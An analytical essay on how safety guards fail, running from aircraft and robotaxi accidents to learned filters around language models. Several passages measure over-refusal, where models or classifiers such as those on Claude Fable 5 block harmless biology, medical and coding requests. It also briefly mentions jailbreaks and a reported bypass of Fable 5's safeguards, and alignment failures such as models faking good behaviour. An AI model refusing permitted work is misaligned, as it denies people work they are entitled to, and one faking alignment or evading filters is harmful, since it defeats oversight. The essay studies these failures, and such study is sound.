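Redundancy appeals to manufacturers partly because it lets them claim failure rates that they could never measure. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) argues that these claims depend on the redundant channels failing independently, which tests can't establish. Suppose two channels each fail once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, engineers can support each figure with about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the channels are independent, they fail together once in 100 million demands, but confirming that rate directly would take about 300 million tests of the pair without a failure.

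Engineers can make the channels different, for example by using different programming languages or measuring temperature in one and pressure in the other. Downer accepts that this helps, but points out that engineers can only make channels differ in the ways they think of. Designers also tend to share assumptions about normal conditions. A 20-pound swan will threaten any engine built to withstand birds of up to 4 pounds, however much its design differs from that of the engine on the other wing.

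In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew through volcanic ash near Jakarta, and all four of its engines stopped. They restarted after the aircraft descended out of the cloud. The industry had considered a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

The device that manages the channels has to be at least as dependable as the system it controls, but if engineers duplicate it, they need another device to choose between the duplicates. They usually hope to make the managing device simple enough to trust, or they leave the decision to a person. Downer notes that giving that decision to a pilot can make an aircraft look more reliable on paper without making it safer, because regulators assess the crew separately.

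Littlewood and Rushby's model partly answers Downer, because it doesn't assume the channels fail independently. But it relies on engineers' judgment of B's probability of imperfection and of C. When Littlewood and Rushby published it, nobody had experience estimating a probability of imperfection. The judgment is easiest to defend when B is small enough for people to examine completely and shares very little with A.

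Downer agrees that redundancy makes aircraft safer, and says that new airliners are generally about as safe as regulators predict. He thinks the predictions are accurate mainly because regulators require new designs to resemble older ones with long records, rather than because the reliability calculations are sound. A company that puts a guard around a new learned model has no comparable record, so errors in its reliability calculations matter more.

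## What do accidents with aircraft and self-driving cars show?

To decide whether a guard is worth having, engineers need to know how it might act wrongly and how much harm that would do. Accident investigations provide good evidence on both, because investigators can often reconstruct what a guard did second by second. In the first two cases below, conventional software caused an aircraft to crash or disrupted its flight. The other three involve self-driving cars, which also use learned models.

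### Qantas flight 72

A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, if the angle at which it meets the air (the angle of attack) is too steep. On an Airbus A330 in normal cruise, the angle of attack is about 2 to 3 degrees. If it gets too high, the aircraft's flight computers push the nose down.

On 7 October 2008, an A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board when its computers wrongly pushed the nose down twice. The first command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

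The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) took three years to investigate. *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011) explains that the aircraft had three sensors for the angle of attack, each connected to its own data unit, and the computers compared all three readings. Normally they used the average of the first two. If one of these differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for the next 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single false reading, but if a second came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could use it.

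One data unit was producing many false readings that day. It was probably labelling values of one quantity as another, so the computers might receive an altitude, for example, as an angle of attack. The flight recorder shows the angle of attack jumping from 2.1 degrees to 50.6 and back in three successive one-second samples.

This unit showed signs of being unreliable. Half of it measured the air around the aircraft, including the angle of attack, and the other half tracked the aircraft's motion. The motion half marked its output as invalid within five seconds of the first errors, almost two minutes before the first dive. But the air-data half kept marking most of its output as valid, and the flight computers kept using it.

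The pilots had little chance of working this out. In those two minutes, according to the ATSB, they heard at least 22 caution chimes, ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings, which implied that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. When the nose dropped, the captain pulled back on his control stick almost immediately, but the aircraft took a second or two to respond. After the second dive, the computers had registered enough faults to switch to a simpler mode without the stall protection. The aircraft did not dive again, although the false readings continued until landing.

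No similar case is known in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. The data unit's fault had appeared only three times in 128 million hours of use, so ordinary testing was very unlikely to reveal it. Airbus's design reviews, safety assessment and simulations had also missed the weakness. The ATSB still found that the design met its certification requirements, which allow an event this serious if it is rare enough.

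Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off both halves of a data unit if the motion half failed. It later changed the software too (ATSB, 2011). The new version has no 1.2-second memory. If a unit's angle readings look inconsistent, the computers reject its air data for the rest of the flight.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and they tended to lift the nose at steep angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle was high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight.

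On 29 October 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flying from Jakarta was reading about 21 degrees too high. In response, MCAS, the aircraft's automatic trim software, pushed the nose down. The captain used a switch on his control column to bring it back up, but this only interrupted MCAS, which could start again five seconds later. It did so more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, one sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to about 75 degrees while the other read about 15. That crash killed 157 people.

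Boeing had relied on pilots to deal with a false activation. They could cut the power to the motor that moved the tail. A Lion Air crew did this the night before the first crash, when the same aircraft had the same fault, and landed safely. But in a 2019 report on Boeing's safety assumptions, America's National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out that the company's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a bad angle sensor sets off, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the speed readings disagree. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back by hand.

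American regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months and required changes to MCAS, which now compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they disagree. It can act only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can't move the tail further than the pilots can compensate for by pulling on the control column.

With only two sensors, the software can't identify the faulty one, so MCAS will be unavailable if a real emergency follows a sensor fault. This seems a minor drawback, since European regulators flew the aircraft without MCAS and found it stable. The limits on how far and how often MCAS can act are at least as important as the second sensor, because they reduce the harm from a false activation, whatever its cause.

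### Uber in Tempe

False activations were also on the minds of Uber's engineers, who tried so hard to prevent them that their test car hardly braked for a real pedestrian. On the night of 18 March 2018, it killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists how the software classified her:

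| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
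| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but it might still have predicted her path if it had not discarded her earlier positions whenever the classification changed. It also treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the people who supervised Uber's test cars told the NTSB that they often encountered pedestrians doing so.

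The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking hard because the company worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but no alert prompted her to do so. She had been streaming a video on her phone and looked up only about a second before the impact.

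When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had programmed it not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and started to plan a gentle slowdown. It was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

Removing the delay might not have helped much by itself, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it detected the emergency. If it had started braking then and the brakes had responded at once, it would still have hit her at roughly 35 mph. With the higher limit that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have hit her at about 23 mph, and a collision at that speed is much less likely to kill.

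The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17, often because slowing the car gave her time to get out of the way, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a stake in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre also recreated the crash on a test track, where the same model of Volvo either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

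Uber's fear of false alarms was reasonable, because needless braking would make rear-end crashes more likely. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit them from behind, though rear-end crashes have many causes. Uber's mistake was to leave nearly all emergencies to one person whose job was to watch a car that usually drove itself. It had used two people per car until the autumn before the crash.

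After the crash, Uber removed the delay and let the car brake hard even when it couldn't avoid a collision. The software now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and could predict a pedestrian crossing the road at any point. Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second person back in the car. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

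### Cruise in San Francisco

A self-driving car also needs a plan for what to do after a collision. Staying put can block traffic or lead to a second crash, so Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, often had its cars pull over. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software chose between pulling over and stopping in place based on what the car had hit, how severe the collision seemed, and which side of the car was hit.

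On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, examined the car's data in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The software worked out where an impact had occurred from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying so close to the car that its laser sensors detected only one raised leg. The software therefore got her position wrong and recorded a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. The car did not need to move because it was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

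A much simpler check eventually stopped the car. One wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, and the software treated this as a mechanical fault. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A camera on the left side showed her legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify or track them.

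Exponent says that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided the first impact. Koopman replies that the car could have, if it had braked as soon as the woman entered its lane. By Exponent's figures, this is true only if the software could react instantly, because the last moment for braking was also the moment she landed. Koopman has a stronger argument about what happened earlier. The car had been tracking both the woman and the other vehicle, which hit her almost three seconds before the Cruise car did. Slowing down at that point would have made sense, even without knowing where she would land.

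Exponent and Koopman agree about the second movement. Exponent says that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Koopman thinks the car should have waited for Cruise's remote staff, who could see and hear what was happening. They connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded robotaxis influenced the decision to design the car this way. That August, a line of stopped Cruise cars had blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach.

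Cruise recalled the collision software on all 950 of its driverless systems and said a car with the new version would have stayed where it was. The company estimated that the old version could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the rate were one every 10 million miles, a fleet would have about a 61% chance of driving five million miles without such a collision.

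### Waymo in the blackout

Waiting for a person works only if someone is free to answer. One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that this is right. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But requests spiked, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park.

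Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This power cut was much larger, and the requests piled up like the calls from the 200 imaginary shuttle buses that all needed help at once.

Waymo is now giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively. This will reduce delays, but the cars may also sometimes cross when a person would have told them to wait. During the blackout, for instance, police had to direct traffic at some junctions, and a car there should follow the officer instead of the four-way-stop rule. Waymo could also keep extra staff on call, or have cars wait where they don't block a junction.

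Waymo's account gives the number of signals its cars crossed, but not how many cars got stuck or for how long. It is therefore good evidence that the fallback failed under heavy use, but it can't show how much harm the failure did compared with the crashes that human confirmation may have prevented.

### How much did learned models matter?

Neither aircraft case involved a learned model. Faulty equipment produced the false readings, and rules written by people turned them into dangerous commands.

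In Tempe, the unstable classification helped cause the crash, and it was the sort of mistake that learned models make. But people had decided that the software should discard an object's history, delay braking and leave emergencies to the operator. The same weakness would have been less dangerous under different rules.

Cruise used a learned model to predict how people and vehicles would move. The model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way by the time the car arrived, so the car kept accelerating as she crossed its lane. Learned models had less to do with the dragging. The software's classification of the woman was unstable, as it had been in Tempe, but Exponent found that this didn't contribute to the decision to pull over. After a collision, the software treated everything except a vehicle or other large object as a possible pedestrian. This was a sensible precaution, but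 it couldn't correct the software's error about the object's position.

In Waymo's case, the cars mostly handled the signals correctly, and the trouble came from a procedure that depended on people being available.

Engineers can read and change a rule much more easily than the parameters of a neural network, and in most of these cases they knew what to repair once they had found the cause. But they could have read the same rules before the accidents, and either didn't notice the danger or accepted it. Engineers still need to check what a simple, conventional guard will do when its information is wrong.

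### What the cases have in common

MCAS is the clearest example of a protection that relied on a single sensor. But extra sensors aren't enough. Flight 72 had three angle sensors, and the Uber car had laser sensing, eight radars and 11 cameras. The Cruise car's camera showed what its laser sensors couldn't. In each case, the rule that chose the action still depended on one piece of information that could be wrong, such as the latest classification in the Uber crash or the last tracked position in the Cruise crash.

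The systems also had evidence that something was wrong before the harm was complete. On flight 72, half of the data unit had flagged itself as faulty. On the MAX, the two sensors gave different readings. Uber's software had recorded a series of positions that led across the road, and Cruise's had detected a pair of legs beside the car. An engineer reviewing a new guard could ask, for each action it can take, what reading would show that the action is a mistake, and whether the guard checks that reading before and during the action.

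A protection can also work for one vehicle and fail for a fleet. Waymo had too few human operators to help all the cars that needed it. All 950 of Cruise's systems had the same flaw, so any of them could have made the same mistake. Tests with a single car can reveal a flaw like Cruise's if engineers think of the right situation, but they can't reveal a shortage of operators.

Several of the repairs made wrong actions less harmful rather than trying to prevent them. MCAS can no longer act repeatedly or overpower the pilots. Airbus's computers stop using a suspicious unit for the rest of the flight, and Cruise's update kept the car still after a collision like the one in October. Such limits are also useful in guards around learned models, because engineers can reduce the damage without predicting every error. But they work only where doing less is safe. Uber's delay also limited what the software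 could do, and it made the outcome worse.

### What accident reports leave out

These five cases make protections look more harmful than they are, because investigators study accidents that happened. If stall protection stops a pilot from losing control, the flight usually lands normally and nobody writes an accident report about it. Suppose a protection prevents 50 crashes, fails to prevent ten and causes two. The accident reports will describe the 12 crashes that happened, but not the 50 that the protection prevented.

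The ATSB reports one false dive of this kind in 28 million flight hours, which suggests that the stall protection rarely does harm. But the ATSB would also need to know how many stalls the protection prevented over the same period to say whether it made the aircraft safer. A few systems record their successes, including the automatic ground-collision avoidance system on some American fighter jets.

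Reports can also omit the most important part of an accident. American rules required Cruise to report the October crash to the national road safety regulator within one day and again after ten days. Neither report mentioned that the car had started moving again and dragged the pedestrian, so a count of harmful fallbacks based on these reports would have missed this one.

A better way to measure the overall effect is to compare many vehicles with and without a protection. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety did this for automatic emergency braking, the kind of system that Uber switched off, in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (2017). She used police-reported crashes in 22 American states from 2010 to 2014. For most systems, she compared cars whose buyers had paid for the option with the same models without it.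 For a low-speed braking system that was standard on some Volvos, she compared those cars with similar ones from other makers.

| System | Change in crashes where the car hit another from behind | Change in such crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −27% | −20% |
| Low-speed automatic braking | −43% | −45% |
| Warning and automatic braking | −50% | −56% |

These are large benefits, but people who pay extra for a safety feature may also drive more carefully. Cicchino adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and sex, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. The Volvo comparison avoids this problem because the system was standard on those cars, and it found a similar benefit. However, Volvos may differ from other cars in other ways.

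The study also found that cars with both warning and automatic braking were 20% more likely to be hit from behind. False activations could explain some of this, but hard braking in a real emergency also gives the driver behind less time to react. Every two-car rear-end crash has one car that hits and one that gets hit, so the average car is equally likely to be either. If a car's chance of hitting another falls by 50% and its chance of being hit rises by 20%, its total risk of a rear-end crash still falls, but only by 15%. The added risk of being hit should shrink as more cars get automatic braking.

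False activations are harder to count, because drivers rarely report one that does no damage. In February 2022, the American road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after receiving 278 complaints that the cars had braked for no apparent reason. That is about one complaint for every 6,000 cars, but the true rate of needless braking could be many times higher. Six of the complaints described collisions with minor injuries. Complaints can show that a problem exists and sometimes how bad it can get, but researchers would need recordings from a representative sample of cars to measure how often it happens.

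The benefit also depends on the conditions. In a later study, *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), Cicchino found that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than similar cars without it. But she found no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night, on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or higher, or when the car was turning.

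## What goes wrong when the safeguard is itself a learned model?

In most of those accidents, the protection followed rules that engineers could read and change. Companies that run language models often can't write such rules, because people can phrase a dangerous request in too many ways to list, so they train a second model to recognise danger and protect the first. Nobody can specify exactly what the second model should block, and it certainly makes mistakes, so engineers can't credit it with a chance of being perfect, as Littlewood and Rushby do with a simple backup. Whether it removes more risk than it adds depends on how many dangerous requests it catches and how many harmless ones it blocks.

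### How a filter works

Most guards around language models are filters, which read the text going in, the text coming out, or both. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by whether they check the request before the model receives it, the model's activations while it works, or the answer before the user sees it. Checking the request first avoids generating an answer that nobody will see, but an innocent-looking request can still lead to a dangerous answer.

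Many filters are classifiers, which score how likely a text is to be harmful and compare the score with a threshold. A reactor's protection system compares a reading with a set point in much the same way. If the score is above the threshold, the system can replace the answer with a refusal or pass the request to a less capable model. Other filters are full language models that write out their reasoning about a request before giving a verdict.

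Running a large filter on every request would be expensive, so Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 has a two-stage cybersecurity safeguard, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A probe that reads the model's activations checks every request, and a second model checks only what the probe flags.

### Why not write rules instead?

A rule that blocks every request containing the words "nerve agent" will stop a student writing about the First World War and miss a chemist who describes a molecule without naming it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, say that written rules are fast and predictable but can't judge whether an action is safe in its context. For example, an AI agent may issue the same command to delete a folder whether the user asked for it or somebody hid the instruction in a web page.

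Many cases in biology are hard to settle with a simple rule. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. A rule against isolating toxins would have blocked this work, and an exception for medical research would let through anyone who claimed to be doing it.

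Learned filters can prevent a lot of harm that rules would miss. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) tested medical chatbots against users trying to extract unsafe advice over several messages. By the fourth message, 78.8% of the answers were unsafe, but this fell to 26.6% when a classifier labelled the messages with safety tags. Anthropic reports that an outside partner's harmful cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, all failed, even when combined with any of 30 published jailbreaks. These were single requests. In longer tasks, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a jailbreak that would work across many kinds of attack.

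### False alarms when harm is rare

Even an accurate filter will mostly flag harmless requests if harmful ones are rare enough. Suppose a company receives a billion requests a day, of which one in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 999,990 |
| Not flagged | 500 | 998,990,010 |
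| Total | 10,000 | 999,990,000 |

There are about a million alarms, and fewer than 1% of them are right.

The filter is still informative, because a flagged request is over 900 times as likely to be harmful as an average one. But it raises about 105 false alarms for each harmful request it stops, so the company can't treat everyone it flags as a criminal. Checking each alarm for one minute would take about 2,100 people working eight hours a day. This many false alarms is well worth accepting if each one slightly worsens an answer and the harm prevented is an attack on a hospital, but not if each one stops urgent work and the harm prevented is an insult.

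Catching more harmful requests hardly changes the share of alarms that are correct. If the filter caught 99% of harmful requests instead of 95%, it would raise only 400 more correct alarms. If it still caught 95% but flagged only one harmless request in 100,000, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and nearly half of all alarms would be correct. To show that a filter's false-alarm rate is this low, engineers would need about 300,000 harmless test requests without a single false alarm, by the 3/n rule, and most published tests use far fewer.

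### How often do filters stop harmless requests?

A user may not know whether a filter blocked a request or the model declined to answer. Many tests of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, count both filter blocks and model refusals. *MultiTurnPSB* tested two language models purely as filters, on 464 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. *SciHazard* (2026) measured refusals of scientific questions. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave each model 12 harmless biology prompts, repeating each prompt five times.

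| Test | Model | Harmless prompts flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| *MultiTurnPSB* | Claude Sonnet, as a filter | 16% |
| *MultiTurnPSB* | GPT-4.1-mini, as a filter | 45% |
| *SciHazard* | GPT-5.4 | 26% |
| *SciHazard* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% |
| *RefusalBench* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% |
| *RefusalBench* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% |

Of the two filters, the one with more false alarms also missed a larger share of the harmful prompts, 5.4% compared with 0.86%. Sonnet 4.6 did worse still on *SciHazard*, where it refused only 54.5% of the harmful questions and a larger share of the harmless ones.

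None of these figures is an everyday error rate. The harmless prompts in *MultiTurnPSB* came from XSTest, whose researchers wrote them to sound dangerous. The *RefusalBench* percentages are what you would get if Opus 4.7 always refused 11 of the 12 prompts and Sonnet 4.6 always refused five, so they may depend on a handful of questions. On more general topics, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. But a low rate isn't enough to show that a safeguard works, because a model with no safeguards would have no false alarms. Mistral Large 3 refused under 1% of all the prompts in *RefusalBench*.

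### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic chose to block almost all biology requests because a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

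Anthropic said that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this includes correct alarms, so it puts an upper limit on the total disruption but isn't a false-positive rate. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief mistook it for one, and said that legitimate security prompts had triggered the filters far more often in his company's tests. Both claims can be true because the 5% is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about computer security or biology.

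Tests that concentrated on those subjects found much higher rates. A pseudonymous tester put 120 exam questions to Fable 5 in June, 15 from each of eight subjects, and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The filter blocked 43 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but only 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. These rates are rough because each subject had only 15 questions, but the filter would be unlikely to block all 15 if its true rate were below about 80%.

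*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) used much larger samples. Fable 5 refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions from a medical licensing exam. With refusals counted as wrong, it scored 79.7%, the lowest of four models, but 96.6% of the answers it gave were correct. It also refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests to suggest diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, and it refused most of these again after the researchers reworded them. The other three models refused none. Requests about severe inherited diseases of childhood were especially likely to fail, so the average again understated how badly the filter worked for one group.

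Okonkwo and colleagues also found no sign of the fallback. Every refused request came back as a refusal from Fable 5, usually with no text. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* probably explains why. The fallback is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who connect their software directly to the model have to set it up themselves. A false alarm can therefore lead to a weaker answer in the apps and no answer in software without the fallback. In a program where several agents work together, one false alarm can stop the whole job.

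The fallback was also common in coding tasks. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents, the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered at least one request in 27.6% of 801 trials. Anthropic reported 20.9% for the same benchmark.

### A deliberate margin

Many of these false alarms were intentional. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company knows are probably harmless but blocks anyway, in case a few are not. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In cybersecurity, the filters block a large fraction of low-risk work, such as scanning systems that anyone can reach. Anthropic says the filters aren't meant to block ordinary debugging or secure coding, though they sometimes do.

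The margin also makes "false positive" ambiguous. *Redeploying Fable 5* uses the term for harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. Anthropic's documents for the later Fable 5.1 define it as a use that the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, a company could reduce its false positives by widening what it intends to block. A user with a harmless question would want to know how many harmless requests are blocked, whether or not the block was intended.

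A company has strong reasons to prefer false alarms to missed detections. Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on it, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. It found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, but still trained a new filter, which stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. One missed detection had made the model unavailable for more than two weeks, whereas the extra false alarms slightly inconvenience many users.

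Later changes partly reduced this problem. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules it uses to train its biology filter, describing harmless uses in detail, and retrained the filter. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Health questions and schoolwork now mostly get through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. The company says it checked that the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but its announcement doesn't give a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from the filter being more accurate rather than more permissive. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin again, although it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch.

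Filters still interrupt the current version, Fable 5.2, and some of these interruptions are justified. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control a laboratory robot. A filter cut off Fable 5.2 at least once in 42 of 340 episodes, all in two tasks. In one of these tasks, the dangerous plan was to mix bleach with hydrochloric acid, which releases chlorine gas.

Users pay for some of the filters' mistakes. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for requests that it blocks before any answer appears if the block is for biology, copying the model or advanced AI development. It says this discourages coordinated attacks, and that its false-positive rates are lowest in these areas. It doesn't charge for such blocks in other areas. If Opus answers instead, the user pays Opus's price for that answer. The filters also read files and search results, so a user can trigger one with text that somebody else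 wrote.

The fallback is still a good idea for most people. Someone who would otherwise have used Opus for everything loses little when Opus answers one request in 20. A false alarm also does less harm when it leads to the fallback instead of a refusal, so Anthropic can tolerate more of them. Biologists and security researchers gain the least, and Anthropic has started programmes that give some of them looser filters after checking who they are.

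### The Cloudflare outage

A learned guard also depends on ordinary software, which can fail even when the model is sound. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visitor is to be a bot. The model needs a file listing its input features, such as traits of a request. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

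On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on a database, according to the company's postmortem (Cloudflare, 2025). The query that built the list of features for its bot-detection model then began returning many rows twice. The feature file normally listed about 60 features, but the new one exceeded the software's limit of 200. On Cloudflare's newer servers, the program that handled traffic crashed, and visitors got an error page instead of the website. The older servers kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned away large numbers of real people.

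The cause was hard to find because the faults came and went. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so every five minutes the network might receive a good file or a bad one. Cloudflare first suspected an attack, partly because its status page, which ran on another company's systems, happened to fail at the same time. Most customers also couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare bot check that had failed. After about three hours, engineers stopped producing new files and restored an old one.

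The limit of 200 was itself a precaution to stop the bot detector from using too much memory. Like CrowdStrike's faulty update, the file came from inside the company and reached every machine quickly. Cloudflare has since said it will check its own files as strictly as it checks data from users, and add more switches for turning a feature off everywhere. It would also have helped to have a simpler rule that the software keeps using the last working file if a new one is too large.

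### Should a failed guard block or allow?

When a guard stops working, the system can *fail closed*, blocking everything the guard would have checked, or *fail open*, letting it all through. In a power cut, a bank vault should fail closed and a fire exit should fail open. When Cloudflare's bot detector broke, its newer servers failed closed, though nobody seems to have chosen this behavior. For most websites, a few hours of extra bots would have done less harm than losing all visitors for that time.

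The company with a billion daily requests must also choose whether to fail open or closed. While its filter works, it blocks about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops. If the filter breaks and the system fails closed, that number rises to about 100,000. This favours failing open, unless the harm could be catastrophic or an attacker can break the filter on purpose and then send harmful requests unchecked. Zhou and colleagues showed in 2026 that attackers can exhaust guards based on language models, denying service to legitimate users.

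How a system handles a guard that has stopped responding can depend on the action. An agent could keep reading files but wait before deleting them or sending money. A company with a weaker model could send all requests to that model until the guard works again.

A less obvious drawback of failing closed is that people look for ways around the guard. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) listed questions for the affected organisations, such as who had approved emergency routing changes and whether staff had moved work to personal devices. If a website's owners route traffic around a broken guard, they have made it fail open without planning to.

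### Do stacked safeguards fail together?

Because filters are imperfect, developers often use several safeguards. Anthropic trains its models to decline dangerous requests, adds filters, and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. If the company in the example added a second filter as good as the first, and the two failed independently, the number of harmful requests getting through each day would fall from 500 to 25. But if half of each filter's misses had a shared cause, such as a language that neither had learned well, more than 250 would get through. False alarms could also nearly double if either filter can block a request.

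Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked how far this problem affects alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave as people intend. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 |
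| AI feedback | Another model rates them by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person judges | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter concepts inside the model | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A model explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models | 2 |

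The first three techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models, but all three may fail under the same five conditions: if models' abilities become extreme or jump suddenly, if models learn early to fake good behaviour, if training on one narrow task causes bad behaviour elsewhere, if judging an answer is no easier than producing it, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. Using all three would therefore add less protection than it seems. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Dung and Mai think that together they would cover almost everything except the last of these conditions. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses, but they may reduce performance so much that companies won't use them.

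Dung and Mai call these judgments exploratory, and base them on reading and argument rather than measurement. Some are debatable even given what the paper itself says. For example, Dung and Mai's comparison treats iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion between models, but in their discussion they say it may be prone to both. They also leave out filters and other monitoring. The paper is useful mainly as a reason to check whether the conditions that defeat existing safeguards would also defeat each new one.

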